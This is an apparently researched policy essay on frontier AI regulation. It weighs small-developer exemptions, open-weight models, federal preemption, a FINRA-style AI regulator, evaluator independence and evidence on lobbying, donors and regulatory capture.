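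Thresholds can also tighten after a law passes. Anthropic wants an agency to review its criteria at least once a year and may eventually replace the computing test with one based on capabilities, because developers keep finding ways to train dangerous models with less computation. The EU Commission can already change its threshold without a new law. If an agency dropped the money tests, a small company with an unusually efficient model could have the same duties as Google. That might be necessary for safety, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer has little money. But a start-up making a three-year plan can't assume it will stay exempt.

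An exemption can also leave out systems that a safety law ought to cover. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the bill applies to a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new system has no earnings from the previous year, so the most powerful model in the world might not be covered for months after its release. The bill also excludes incidents during structured tests and systems that a company hasn't offered to others. It would therefore not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed only two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

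Lawmakers who exempt small developers accept some risk in return for more competition. The trade looks good while only rich companies can train dangerous models, but gets worse as training gets cheaper. Lawmakers could require a start-up whose model shows a dangerous capability to submit it for one free government test, without the reports and audits required of larger companies.

### Models that anyone can download

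Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Several of the proposed duties make little sense for these open-weight models, because a developer can't report incidents it never sees, withdraw a model from computers it doesn't control or protect weights it has already released. For example, Anthropic's framework would let an agency require a company to restrict access to a model already in use, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

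Khan concludes that OpenAI's plan "structurally exempts open models" from incident reporting. But a law that required every developer to keep the ability to shut its model down would make it unlawful to publish weights. The legislature's wording would therefore determine whether the law unfairly exempts open-weight developers or requires something they cannot do.

Both closed and open-weight models can be tested before release, but the results may differ. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would judge the risk that remains after "active safeguards". A closed developer can point to filters and to staff who watch for abuse, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. So of two equally capable models, the open one is more likely to fail. This difference has a safety reason, but failing the open model would also spare closed developers a free competitor. A commercial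 motive would be easier to suspect if a closed developer asked for limits on open-weight models no more dangerous than what people could already download.

Start-ups that are exempt from a rule could also lose from it. Many build on open-weight models because they can run them cheaply and adapt them freely. If the rule stopped developers from releasing those models, the start-ups would have to buy access from frontier developers, whom they may also compete with. A fair account of the rule's effect on small companies therefore has to include its effect on the models they use.

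The effect of limiting closed models depends on how far open models lag behind them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025, more than a year ago, that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. He has a commercial interest in the comparison, but both estimates put the gap at months rather than years. If testers found in January that a closed model could help make a pathogen, and open models were six months behind, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability by July. Testing closed models would then warn people to prepare defences, but it couldn't keep the capability out of reach for long.

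### Why a federal rule can appeal to companies

A company that prefers no regulation may still want a federal law if it displaces stricter state laws. Suppose a developer expects three states to adopt audit rules costing it $10 million each. A federal rule that costs $15 million and overrides all three saves it $15 million. The saving could be larger if one of the states wanted the power to block releases. So a company's support for a federal rule doesn't, on its own, show that it wants more regulation overall.

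As early as October 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed an explicit trade in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, pairing disclosure duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on several kinds of state AI law. The Great American AI Act also offered a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that more than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against it, warning that the tech industry would use it in court to strike down state measures. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill on frontier developers had died after the White House opposed it.

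OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on preemption than on most other points. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, strengthen CAISI and then override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Khan worries that Congress could override the state laws in a day, while federal testing methods and a supply of qualified auditors might take years to develop, leaving neither level of government with working rules in the meantime.

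Anthropic says Congress should preempt state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and only for the specific functions that regime takes over. Thezvi quotes Amodei as writing in November that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". A floor lets states demand more, so it removes most of what a company would gain from preemption. On this issue Anthropic is asking for less than its commercial interest would suggest, although a promise about a future bill requires little sacrifice until Congress has to vote on a real one.

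The companies also differ on legal liability. OpenAI opposes "blanket" protection from liability, which leaves room for narrower protection. Anthropic proposes in its framework that obeying the federal rules should not confer immunity, or even a presumption against liability, under state law.

Industry groups argue that preemption mainly helps small firms. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said in December that inconsistent state rules could cost smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a fair point about rules for products sold in every state, since a small firm has to pay a lawyer to read each one. But it applies poorly to the FRONTIER Act, which would block new state duties for developers on risk transparency,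 outside audits and incident reports, while keeping state rules for the businesses and people who use AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). The California and New York laws on frontier models hardly affect small firms, so frontier developers would get most of the benefit from blocking laws like them.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA also cites an estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which $561 billion is extra tax revenue that the group's own economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is therefore almost no help in working out what any developer pays to comply.

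The industry is now less likely to get a federal law that preempts stricter state AI laws. On 19 November Trahan's office released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that would let more protective state laws stand. Democrats won at least 259 House seats in the midterm elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and will control both chambers from January. If the companies that praised a national framework lose interest once it only sets minimum standards, that will suggest they wanted it for the preemption.

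### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of regulator, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* explains that frontier developers would fund the AI version and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass before its developer could sell it in the United States. The rule would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

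The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed or praised the plan within about a day. The administration was considering something similar, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Amodei preferred a federal agency with its own power to block unsafe models.

FINRA's record is only a partial guide, because it oversees more than 3,000 firms and doesn't depend on any one of them. An AI body would get most of its money from about five companies, and any of them could threaten it with a budget crisis, so the agency supervising it would matter a lot. Andrew Tuch, a law professor quoted in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026), stresses that FINRA can design its own rules but the SEC has to approve them. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a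 Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

The Constitution may also limit what a private body can do. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems can't detect the risks of advanced models or judge developers' precautions, and asks whether a FINRA for AI would survive in court, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The broker Alpine Securities raised a similar objection to FINRA, and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A developer whose model failed a private test could demand the same kind of review, so the government would probably still need staff to review the tests.

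The exemption for start-ups may protect them less than it seems. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would show that a laboratory matters, and called it a "prestige kind of asset". Customers may then prefer tested models, much as websites kept their large suppliers after Europe's privacy law. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that haven't passed a recognised evaluation. A start-up with a strong model might therefore be unable to sell to a bank or a government department without the test, even if the law doesn't require it. Letting any developer volunteer for the test at a price it can afford would solve most of this problem.

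### Testing that costs newcomers less

The government could do the testing itself. Khan argues that private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to handle, but that a public team could handle about five developers and would be easier to keep independent because the companies wouldn't pay it. Anthropic agrees that a government agency would "ideally" do this work. A public test could be free for the newcomer and as strict as a private one. But the agency would have to compete with AI companies for the same experts, and many of the people it hired would come from those companies or hope to join them. Recusal rules and waiting periods before officials take industry jobs would help with the second problem.

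Public testing also requires a decision about delays. OpenAI's rule lets a company release its model if CAISI runs late. This protects newcomers from waiting in a queue for years, but it also lets a dangerous model out when the agency is short of staff. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. One extra month, for example, would give the testers time to finish while keeping most of the protection for newcomers.

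If companies have to pay for testing, scaling fees to revenue would remove most of the advantage that a flat fee gives the leaders. Suppose one challenger earns $600 million, four leaders earn $10 billion each, and the five must raise $100 million in total. A flat fee takes $20 million from each. A proportional fee of about 0.25 per cent takes $1.5 million from the challenger and $24.6 million from each leader. The tests are the same under either fee, so the change doesn't reduce safety. It's hard to think of a safety reason for a leader to oppose the proportional fee, so its position on fees is useful evidence about its motives. The money should go into a common fund so that the largest payers can't bargain directly with the tester.

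With several competing evaluators, a newcomer could go to another if one was slow, expensive or too close to an incumbent. Amodei's June essay includes this option under the name "regulatory markets". Private organisations would test models against government standards, and the government would inspect those organisations. The Great American AI Act draft used a version in which each large developer would retain an organisation licensed by CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

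Evaluators could compete by being lenient, a risk Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping." It suggests that agencies should rate evaluators and assign the good ones to developers at random, with the evaluators paid from a common fund.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence for that remedy from another field. It describes an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. Some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might check the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. But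 it suggests that competition between AI evaluators would be safe only if developers couldn't choose which evaluator got the work.

Auditors in Gujarat could measure smoke and dust with accepted instruments, but nobody has an agreed way to measure whether people could lose control of an AI system or how close it is to building its own successor. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with frontier developers, using measurements that the developers supply. Khan considers this the plan's most lasting source of influence, because whoever defines the test also defines what counts as dangerous. A test based on one company's safety technique could exclude a challenger even if it faced no fee or queue. To prevent this, she recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their wording. Challengers should also be able to propose a different way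 to meet the same standard, but would have to show that it works.

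## How company money and personal ties reach the policy debate

A developer that supplies the measurements for a safety test gains some influence over the rules that rely on the test. It can also hire lobbyists, help elect the legislators who vote on those rules, and pay for research those legislators read. Going into the 2026 elections, most of the AI money on public record came from companies and investors who wanted fewer or lighter rules. But groups seeking stricter rules have rich backers too, some of whom own part of Anthropic.

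### What lobbying reports reveal

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter. According to those reports, Meta spent about $26.3 million in 2025, Nvidia about $4.9 million, Anthropic about $3.1 million and OpenAI about $3 million. In 2024, Anthropic spent about $0.7 million and OpenAI less than $1.8 million. Reports for the last quarter of 2026 aren't due until January 2027, so full-year spending for 2025 and 2026 can't be compared yet.

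The totals are a poor guide to what each company lobbied for. A company must list the bills and issues it raised, but need not say whether it supported or opposed them. Meta's total covers all its federal lobbying, including on privacy and children's online safety. Anthropic and OpenAI spent nearly the same amount even though they disagree about whether federal law should override state law. The federal reports also leave out lobbying of state governments, which passed the American laws on frontier models.

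Still, on these figures, developers who favour regulation do not appear to outspend everyone else. Meta alone spent more than eight times as much as Anthropic.

### Election groups on both sides

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, but they must name their donors. Non-profit groups that campaign but have another main purpose usually don't have to.

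The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The group announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set up its own groups, mainly for state elections, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was putting $65 million into them.

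That same month, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit led by two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. The non-profit works with one super PAC for each party.

| Group | Main AI donors | Money reported by February 2026 | What it wants | What the donors could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans | $125 million raised in 2025 | One national framework in place of differing state laws | Lower compliance costs, fewer state duties |
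| Meta's groups | Meta | $65 million | State politicians friendly to AI companies | Fewer state duties |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic | Transparency rules, limits on chip exports, no preemption without strong federal safeguards | Weaker Chinese competitors, a better reputation, rules close to its own practice |

Leading the Future had raised more than six times what Anthropic gave. The overall gap was somewhat smaller, because Public First Action was also seeking money elsewhere and hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in all. These figures come from the start of the election year, so they don't show what each side had spent by November.

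Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as a defender of start-ups and owns shares in hundreds of them. It has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so lighter rules would benefit its holdings in both small and large developers. The Brockmans gave as individuals, but their interest lies mainly with OpenAI. It would be odd for the president of one of the two leading developers to finance a campaign against strict rules if established developers mainly wanted such rules to keep competitors out. A single federal law that replaced stricter state laws would suit OpenAI much better.

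Anthropic's gift also fits its commercial interests. Limits on chip exports would slow its Chinese competitors without costing it anything, since it doesn't sell chips. Transparency rules would require few changes from it because it already publishes much of what they call for. Its opposition to broad preemption is harder to explain by profit.

Both sides spent money on the congressional race of Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He was Leading the Future's first target. By February 2026 the group had spent more than $1 million on advertisements against him, while a super PAC allied with Public First Action had spent $450,000 supporting him, according to TechCrunch. Some of the attacks had little to do with AI rules and criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use, although Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's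 donors, co-founded that company.

Votes in such a race are weak evidence of what the public thinks of AI safety. The spending may matter more to politicians in other states, who can see that sponsoring a similar bill might draw similar spending against them.

### Whether experts fear strict rules or weak ones

The accusation against Anthropic assumes that AI companies use their influence to get strict rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts a more open question in January and February 2024, about what a captured AI policy would look like and how companies were trying to bring it about.

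The 17 interviews were with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most of the interviewees were American, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Each looked at a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. It means getting policymakers to see a problem in the industry's terms, for example as a race with China in which any rule is a handicap. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which researchers come to depend on companies for money or computing power, came up in 10. Experts described donations and gifts as important at the time in only four interviews, although one said many officials had read a 2023 announcement by Andreessen Horowitz as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose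 AI.

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, duties for the businesses using a model instead of its developer, and laws that leave companies to regulate themselves. Companies occasionally ask for regulation, and the experts disagreed about why. One thought some companies were really concerned about public safety, while another thought large companies wanted a political advantage over less popular competitors. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

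Only three interviews discussed using AI rules against competitors. One expert said developers weren't yet trying to use rules this way because they hadn't turned their products into a successful business. Another thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer came closer to Sacks's view, saying a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors would have to match them.

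The first expert's reason no longer holds, because Anthropic and OpenAI now earn billions of dollars and have a great deal to protect. The same experts might answer differently today. The sample was also small and not random, and the number of interviews that mention a channel doesn't measure how much influence passes through it. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured.

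The study itself has an indirect tie to Anthropic. Wei was a fellow at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose president, Jason Matheny, had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board. According to Anthropic's page on the trust, Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. The study's interviews began shortly afterwards. Someone who distrusts Anthropic could object that a RAND study would naturally report a fear of weak rules.

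*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because it could be captured. Yet the paper describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". It predicts that groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, would put at least as much pressure on a regulator as technology companies would. If that is right, a law that keeps AI out of medicine might result more from lobbying by doctors than from lobbying by AI developers.

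### What news reports can show about capture

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study by critics of the whole industry, also found companies mostly resisting rules. It sorted the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The two most common justifications were both arguments for less regulation. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

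Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture there is, and the count can't be used to measure it, partly because of how the articles were chosen. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had built up while discussing capture with each other. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, although the researchers' summary of the study describes all 100 as coming from around those events. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles, so the result depends heavily on how they were chosen.

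Two researchers independently labelled the mechanisms in each article. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a shared list. Discussion can correct mistakes, but another pair might have settled on a different list.

The definition is also broad, with 27 mechanisms that include breaking existing laws, exaggerating what a product can do, and complaining about unfair rules. A company that violates copyright may deserve a penalty, but it hasn't influenced a regulator by doing so. None of the mechanisms is specifically a request for stricter rules that would burden competitors, so the study wasn't designed to test the accusation that companies seek such rules. It does document well how often reporters record companies arguing against regulation.

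### The evidence that companies give to agencies

After Congress passes a law, federal agencies usually write the detailed rules and must first invite public comment. An industry could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check, a practice scholars call information capture.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the citations and checked samples by hand. Businesses cited fewer sources than nearly every other group. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses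 did.

Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work once the researchers allowed for other differences. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

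Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone probably aren't how AI companies achieve information capture. That seems fair, but citations are a limited measure of an information advantage. A developer can describe its own unpublished safety tests without citing anything, and officials may have no other source for that information. Their business category also includes every kind of firm, from frontier developers to companies that only use AI, so the result may not hold for the few firms at issue here.

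The study also couldn't test whether the comments changed anything, since many of the proposals haven't led to a final rule. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on other federal rules, which has mixed results. Some of it found that businesses influence the final text more than other commenters do, but a study of 854 rules by Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

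Companies can gain influence by knowing more than regulators, even if they submit no comments. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for one technology are prone to capture by the largest technology companies, which are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. One reason is that agencies lack the expertise to regulate a new technology and turn to the industry for guidance. Even officials who understand existing AI models may have to ask developers how newer ones work.

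This explains why capture might happen, but it can't show that it has. Dickinson, a law professor, expects such laws to entrench incumbents. An agency that relies on developers for information could write rules that only those developers can meet, but it could just as well accept their assurance that no rule is necessary. Dickinson takes the danger of entrenchment as a reason to rely on older general law, such as negligence and fraud. But a judge hearing a negligence case would also have to find out what a developer knew, and the developer would still hold much of that evidence.

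### Safety work in place of a law

Companies can also use talk of safety to argue for weaker rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) explains how this might work. It builds on an idea from the law professor Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how programmers designed file-sharing software to get around copyright law.

Their main example is testing for dangerous capabilities. A developer promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of danger. It presents the tests as rigorous enough for the public to trust the promise, but it also says the science of testing is too young for lawmakers to require anything specific yet. More research then makes the promise look more credible, which gives lawmakers a reason to wait longer.

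Yew and Judge quote companies making both halves of this argument. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive models, Amodei wrote that the science was young and that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that work on measuring risk was at an early stage and that officials should help it mature.

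Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the final law contains a partial exemption. Meta and IBM belong to a coalition that asked for similar exceptions in the California bill. A company that releases open-weight models could save a lot of money if lawmakers accept its own definition of "open".

Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless, and none of this shows that they are. Their argument is conceptual, and they picked examples that fit it. They did not check whether any legislature would have passed a stricter law if the companies had kept quiet. The claim that testing is immature can be correct even if it is convenient.

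The fate of SB 1047 shows how hard it is to prove influence even when the lobbying is public. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how large parts of the industry fought the bill, though it applied to a very narrow class of models. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then cautiously supported the amended version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying among other things that a law based on a model's size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. It is unclear whether the companies persuaded him or he would have vetoed it anyway, but the defeat of this safety bill is still the industry's best-documented success so far.

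### Investors who also fund safety groups

Critics of the safety movement also point to donors who invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested too. Both are among the largest donors to groups that warn about dangerous AI. If those groups obtain rules that help Anthropic, the donors' shares might become more valuable.

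Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, so he should no longer profit from it personally. Some conflict of interest remains, because if Anthropic grows more valuable, there could still be more money for the causes he supports, including groups that comment on Anthropic.

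The closest personal tie has also been public since 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its account of the grant that its director, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Disclosure lets readers take such a relationship into account, but it doesn't make the people involved neutral about each other's work.

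Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with expertise in AI and biotechnology in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon names Open Philanthropy as a funder. Critics quoted in the article feared that the fellows would focus attention on distant catastrophes and on licensing, which would suit OpenAI and Anthropic.

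Two months later Politico described a similar arrangement funded by companies. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported fellowships through the American Association for the Advancement of Science that placed AI experts in Senate offices. If outside funding makes the fellows suspect in one case, it does in the other too. The second arrangement has a more direct link to companies, because Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker with no AI model to sell.

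A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical staff sometimes make offices less likely to support "the most extreme" rules. That might mean fellows talk legislators out of bad ideas, or that they share the industry's outlook. It's difficult to know which without comparing similar offices with and without a fellow, and none of the studies above did this.

### Where a shared network becomes control

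People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI were a small group ten years ago, and many of them have worked together, lived together or taken money from the same donors, so ties between them are unsurprising. Such a network can spread the same mistakes to everyone in it. Saying that someone controls an organisation is a stronger claim than saying they have ties to it. Control requires the power to make the organisation take a position it would otherwise reject, for instance by threatening to withdraw money it can't replace, dismissing its leaders or blocking a publication.

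The Future of Life Institute is a good test of whether Tallinn's investment in Anthropic influences advocacy, because he co-founded the institute and sits on its board. In 2023 it published an open letter, which Tallinn signed, calling for a six-month pause that would have applied to Anthropic too. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. These positions are hard to explain as attempts to protect an investment in Anthropic.

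The institute also does not depend financially on its AI investors. It says its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who donated digital coins worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021.

Yew and Judge are both affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which started in 2016 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. Their critique nevertheless uses statements by Amodei and Anthropic as prime examples of safety talk that holds off regulation. So money from Open Philanthropy's network doesn't reliably lead to agreement with Anthropic.

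Public First Action has a much closer tie to Anthropic. If the group reached its fundraising target, Anthropic's $20 million would make up 27 to 40 per cent of its money. A group that depends so heavily on one company would find it hard to campaign for a law that the company strongly opposed, even if nobody at Anthropic told it what to do. Leading the Future depends on its largest donors in the same way. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules, so its views and those of Public First Action may not be independent.

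Donors can also distort which views get heard without changing anyone's mind or controlling what people say. One of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Philanthropists can do the same. Suppose ten researchers hold ten different views on AI, and a donor pays for two of them to work in Washington full time. Legislators will mostly meet those two, even though all ten are sincere.

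### Employees who own shares

Staff at AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares, so a researcher or policy adviser who speaks about regulation may have a lot of money at stake. An organisation that refuses corporate donations can still receive money from these employees, because its policy may not cover personal donations.

This tie will probably grow. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. A stock market listing would make Anthropic's shares easier to sell. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, one per cent of it is worth nearly $10 billion, more than seventy times what Leading the Future raised in 2025. If even a small part of this wealth went to AI safety groups, much of the field could come to depend on one developer's valuation. Groups that want the public to see them as independent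 should therefore disclose large gifts from AI companies' shareholders as well as from the companies.

Shares give employees a reason to protect their company, but warnings about AI don't always protect it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares he would have received by staying. That makes his warning hard to explain as an attempt to make money through Anthropic.

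Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back the shares of former staff who refused to sign. These choices are strong evidence that both men were sincere, but they don't show whether the men are right about the danger or what the many employees who stayed believe. Some of those employees may have the same fears but think they can do more good from inside, and their shares make that conclusion more comfortable.

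### How independent METR is

Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator, but Sacks denied that it was independent of Anthropic. An evaluator might depend on a company through money, people or access, and METR's situation is different for each.

METR says on its website that it has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It has accepted free model access and computing credits, which it needs to do the work. Its largest publicly announced gift, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by the conference organiser TED. These disclosures don't support a claim that Anthropic funds METR.

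METR does have personal ties to AI developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. In 2023 Anthropic named Christiano as one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR was still part of his organisation for much of that year, so he had a say in governing the developer while leading the evaluator's parent body. METR became independent that December, and Christiano left the trust in April 2024 to work for the government. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, and this overlap ended more than two years before Sacks wrote his post.

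Companies have the most power over METR through the access they grant it. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication, because OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR added that this was not true of its other reports. The clearest documented case of a company holding a veto over METR's work therefore involves OpenAI, not Anthropic. Any evaluator that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid angering the companies that grant it, and evaluators who work inside a company would depend even more on its goodwill. A legal right of access would protect METR's independence more than a change of donors would.

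METR has also published results that an AI company would rather not see. In a 2025 experiment, it gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random when they could use AI tools. The programmers, who mostly used Anthropic's Claude models, expected the tools to save time but took 19 per cent longer with them. This is good evidence that METR will publish commercially embarrassing findings about Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of how METR would act if it had to tell Anthropic not to release a model, because nothing in the experiment threatened METR's access or a major launch.

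METR has its own interest, since people fund it because they think dangerous capabilities are worth measuring. That would bias it toward taking risks seriously at every company, whereas Sacks accuses it of favouring one. The disclosures indicate that Anthropic does not pay METR, so he is wrong if that is what he means, but he is right that the two organisations grew out of the same small community.

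### Advocates who want more than the companies accept

Many of the safety movement's demands go beyond what would serve AI companies' interests, which suggests that the companies don't direct it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, a much stronger measure than Amodei's plan for pacing. Anthropic and OpenAI owe much of their value to investors' hopes for far more capable systems, so an effective ban would cost them more than it would cost any start-up.

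The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also wants a halt. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments should stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. The institute has received money from both Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, so these donors have supported people who want to end the business Anthropic was founded to pursue.

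A demand for a ban could still help the companies by accident. Audits and published safety plans look moderate next to a bill that forbids superintelligence, so legislators who want to do something may settle for them. Yandle's Baptists helped his bootleggers in much the same way, without meeting them. But if talk of human extinction persuades voters, audits may no longer satisfy them, and the companies will have helped create a movement they can't control.

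The fear is also much older than the firms. In 1951 Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably surpass human abilities and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine that could design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky helped found what became his institute in 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI and twenty-one years before Anthropic. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper about accidents in machine learning, when he worked at Google.

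So the companies did not invent the danger to justify licences or sell their products. The history doesn't show how serious the danger is, though, and people can exploit an old and sincere fear for profit. It also doesn't explain why this fear gets so much more attention in Washington than it did in 2015. Part of the reason is surely that the models have improved so much, and part is that donors paid for the institutes, fellowships and research that put the subject in front of legislators. Other worries had fewer wealthy backers. One academic told Wei and colleagues that an outsized focus on generated text and images had led people to ignore the use of AI in policing, surveillance and war.

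## How to tell a self-interested position from a sound one

Donations, shares and friendships give people on both sides of this debate a motive for what they say, but a motive doesn't make a claim false. Judging a claim true or false solely by its source is the genetic fallacy. *Arguments X*, a textbook chapter on reasoning, gives the example of one reader who dismisses a report that tax cuts will boost growth because it appeared in the Wall Street Journal, and another who dismisses a report that tax cuts will increase inequality because it came from National Public Radio. Both readers may be right about the bias, but that doesn't show that either report is wrong.

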